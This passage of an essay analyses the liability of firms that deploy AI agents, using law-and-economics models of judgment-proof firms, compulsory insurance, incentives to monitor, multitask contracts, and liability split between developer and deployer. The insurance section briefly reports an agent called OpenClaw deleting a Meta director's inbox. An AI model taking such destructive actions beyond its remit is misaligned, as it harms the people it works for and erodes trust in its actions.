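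*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. A large AI company could put itself in a similar position by running risky agents through a subsidiary with few assets.

In Shavell's analysis, limited assets weaken the incentive to take care less under negligence than under strict liability. If courts always detected missing care, the firm in this example would take both precautions under negligence once it could pay 333, because 10 + 0.06 × 333 is about 30. Under strict liability, it would need to be able to pay 500. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite conclusion where care costs money, since money spent on care is no longer available for victims. Subtracting the cost of care from the firm's assets raises the negligence threshold to about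 343 and leaves the strict liability threshold at 500, so Shavell's conclusion still holds here, though it might not with other numbers.

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. The firm with 300 would not buy full cover voluntarily, because that would raise its costs from 28 to at least 50. If the law required cover and the insurer could observe the hidden care, a fair premium would be 60 without that care and 20 with it. The firm's total cost would be 70 without the hidden care and 50 with it, so it would take both precautions.

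If the insurer couldn't observe the care, it would charge 60 either way, and the firm would skip the care to save 20. Insurance would still discourage the firm from using agents worth less than 70. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches the same result in general form, and adds that such requirements can keep firms with few assets out of worthwhile activities. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), studies of environmental liability found strong evidence that firms unable to pay take too little care, and that compulsory insurance can help.

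An insurer that can't observe care could instead leave part of every loss with the firm. By the earlier calculation, that part would have to be at least 500, which the firm with 300 can't pay. So a small insured firm keeps its reason to prevent harm only if the insurer can check how much care it takes.

Insurers are not yet good at pricing the risk from AI agents. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li, an actuary, describes an agent called OpenClaw that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory, and notes that it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. Li thinks sparse records and unpredictable behaviour make the risk difficult to price.

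Some insurers have responded by quietly adding absolute exclusions for claims arising from "autonomous decision-making systems", according to Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026). Others see an opportunity to sell coverage. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) announced a policy in November for American businesses that use agents. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports limits of $2 million to $50 million on such policies. The lowest limit would be just enough to cover the cold-storage warehouse's spoiled food, but the highest is far below the Future of Life Institute's threshold for a catastrophe.

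### Firms that would rather not know

So far the example has assumed that somebody always discovers who caused the loss. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) examines employee misconduct when a firm's own searches produce the evidence against the firm.

In their example, a firm that doesn't monitor its staff has five cases of wrongdoing, each with a one-in-five chance of being discovered. Monitoring reduces the cases to three but raises the chance of discovering each one to one in two. If F is the penalty for each discovered case, the firm expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F = F without monitoring and 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F with it, plus the cost of monitoring. So it doesn't monitor, and a higher penalty gives it even more reason not to.

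An AI developer deciding whether to search its old logs, as Anthropic did, could face the same choice. Unlike an employee, an agent isn't deterred by the prospect of being caught, so a search prevents later incidents only if the developer fixes the problems it finds. The choice arises only for harm that might otherwise stay hidden, unlike the break-in at Hugging Face, which noticed the intruder itself.

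For this reason, Arlen and Kraakman prefer different rules for different measures. A spending limit makes harm less likely without exposing the firm to liability, so strict liability gives the firm enough reason to adopt it. Monitoring, investigating and reporting can expose the firm, so the law should make them duties and reward firms that carry them out. Their remedy combines the two rules by setting a high penalty and reducing it for firms that did their duty. The reduced penalty still equals the harm divided by the chance of discovery.

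Suppose each case in their example does harm of 100, and monitoring costs 50. A firm that monitors would pay 100 ÷ 1/2 = 200 for each discovered case. It would expect to pay 3 × 1/2 × 200 = 300, or 350 including the monitoring, which is also the total cost to everyone. If the full penalty were 400, a firm that didn't monitor would expect to pay 5 × 1/5 × 400 = 400, so it would do better to monitor.

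A firm that monitors has its penalty halved. In the example of the 1,000 loss, halving the penalty would leave the hidden care barely worth taking. Here the firm still has a reason to take care because the penalty starts at four times the harm. A court that awards damages equal only to the harm can't offer a large reduction without making care unprofitable. The extra damages that Weil proposes for near-catastrophes might make such a reduction possible.

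Recent writing on AI partly agrees with this approach. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a scheme in which firms that find violations through audits, disclose them promptly and correct them could receive reduced penalties or immunity. On Arlen and Kraakman's reasoning, reducing penalties is sensible but immunity goes too far, because it would remove the penalty that deters firms from causing harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also warns against blanket immunity in exchange for certification. It says that companies bury investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and that there are signs of this in cyber insurance. A negligence rule can therefore also discourage firms from looking for problems, unless it treats a failure to look as negligence in itself.

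*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding from case studies of nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity that transparency reduces liability for responsible developers. This is more plausible for aviation, where crashes can't be hidden, than for cases where no outsider knows that a log exists.

### Using both kinds of evidence

A court that can't observe how much care someone took has to rely on indirect evidence. Holmstrom (1979) proved in *Moral hazard and observability* that any additional information about what a person did, however imperfect, can improve a contract that otherwise depends on results alone. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) restated the principle, saying that extra evidence is valuable only if it reveals something the existing evidence doesn't.

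In the example, a loss is evidence that the firm skipped the hidden care. Suppose every firm has the visible control and half also take the hidden care. Losses occur at 6% of the firms without that care and 2% of those with it, so three-quarters of the firms that cause a loss skipped it. A year without a loss reveals almost nothing, because 94% of the firms that skip the hidden care also avoid a loss. Under a safe harbour, the court ignores the loss once it has seen the visible control, and so discards the best evidence of whether the firm took hidden care. But a quarter of the firms that cause a loss did take it, which is a reason to look at logs and test results as well.

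The principle assumes that the person being judged dislikes risk. Holmström notes that if he doesn't mind risk, making him bear the result is enough. This is why strict liability works in the example without evidence about controls. That evidence matters more for a firm that fears a ruinous judgment.

*The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) shows that informative evidence can be worthless when the payment can't change in response to it. A missing log can't increase what a firm pays if the firm has already lost everything it owns, but evidence that it was careful can still reduce what it owes. In the example, a firm able to pay between 333 and 500 takes the hidden care under negligence with perfect evidence, but not under strict liability.

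### Neglected tasks and divided jobs

The firm in the example can buy the two precautions separately, but in practice the same engineers may have to both write documents for the auditor and look for ways around the spending limit.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analyse this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for other tasks that compete for the same person's time. A large reward for a complete log could therefore lead an AI company to take less of the care that others can't observe than it would with no reward. The results of the forecasting tournament are consistent with this.

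In their model, Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest making one person responsible for each task and giving the tasks that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure to different people. The marketplace's compliance officer could then answer for the limit and the log, while someone else had the time to study fraud and the authority to act on what she found.

Corts (2007) shows that sharing poorly measured tasks among several people can sometimes work better than making one person responsible for them. Either way, the employer must still bear the consequences of the outcome. Otherwise, nobody above the staff has a reason to divide the work well.

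### Several firms sharing control

When different companies control the precautions, no common employer oversees them. Suppose the developer can provide the hidden care and the deployer can run the visible control. If they split the loss equally, each pays 500. The deployer installs the control because it costs 10 and saves the deployer 0.04 × 500 = 20, but the developer only breaks even on the hidden care. If a third company takes an equal share, the developer pays 333. The hidden care would then save it only about 13, so it skips the care. With four companies, as in the PocketOS case, each pays 250, and the deployer only breaks even on the visible control.

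A contract between the companies can't easily solve this, because it would have to require care that nobody can check. A better rule would make the developer pay for the loss unless the deployer failed to run the visible control, in which case the deployer would pay. This adapts a rule that Shavell analyses, under which the party that causes an accident is strictly liable unless the victim was careless.

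Under this rule, a deployer that skips the control saves 10 but faces at least a 2% chance of paying 1,000, an expected cost of at least 20. The developer can therefore expect the deployer to use the control. Its own expected cost is 40 if it takes the hidden care (20 for the care and 20 in expected liability) and 60 if it doesn't, so it takes the care. The victim is compensated either way, and the court has to examine only the visible control. The developer can include the remaining expected loss in its price, which discourages deployers from using the agent for work of little value.

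In real disputes, Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* expects businesses to blame developers, and developers to reply that the business set up the agent badly. *Acting with AI* (2026) would have courts divide fault when they can reconstruct how the people and the AI planned the action together, but it accepts that strict liability serves victims better when that evidence is missing. If victims could recover in full from any of the companies, they would also not have to wait while the companies argued, but how the companies finally divided the cost would still determine how careful each of them was.

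### What the example leaves out

The example treats a firm as one person who minimises costs, but executives may leave before a claim arrives, and engineers may care about safety even without the threat of liability. It also ignores reputation and the cost of lawsuits, which may be more common under strict liability.

Every loss in the example is the same size, and money can repair it. That isn't true of deaths or uninsurable catastrophes, so a regulator may have to require precautions against them directly, even if it can verify only some of those precautions. The victims in the example also can't protect themselves, which is realistic for the marketplace's sellers but less so for a company that gives an agent its passwords.

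The probabilities are the least certain numbers. If the hidden care lowered the chance of a loss only from 6% to 5%, it would cost 20 and save 10, and the firm would be right to skip it. Researchers can estimate such effects for seat belts from many years of accidents, but the record for AI agents is short and omits harm that nobody noticed.
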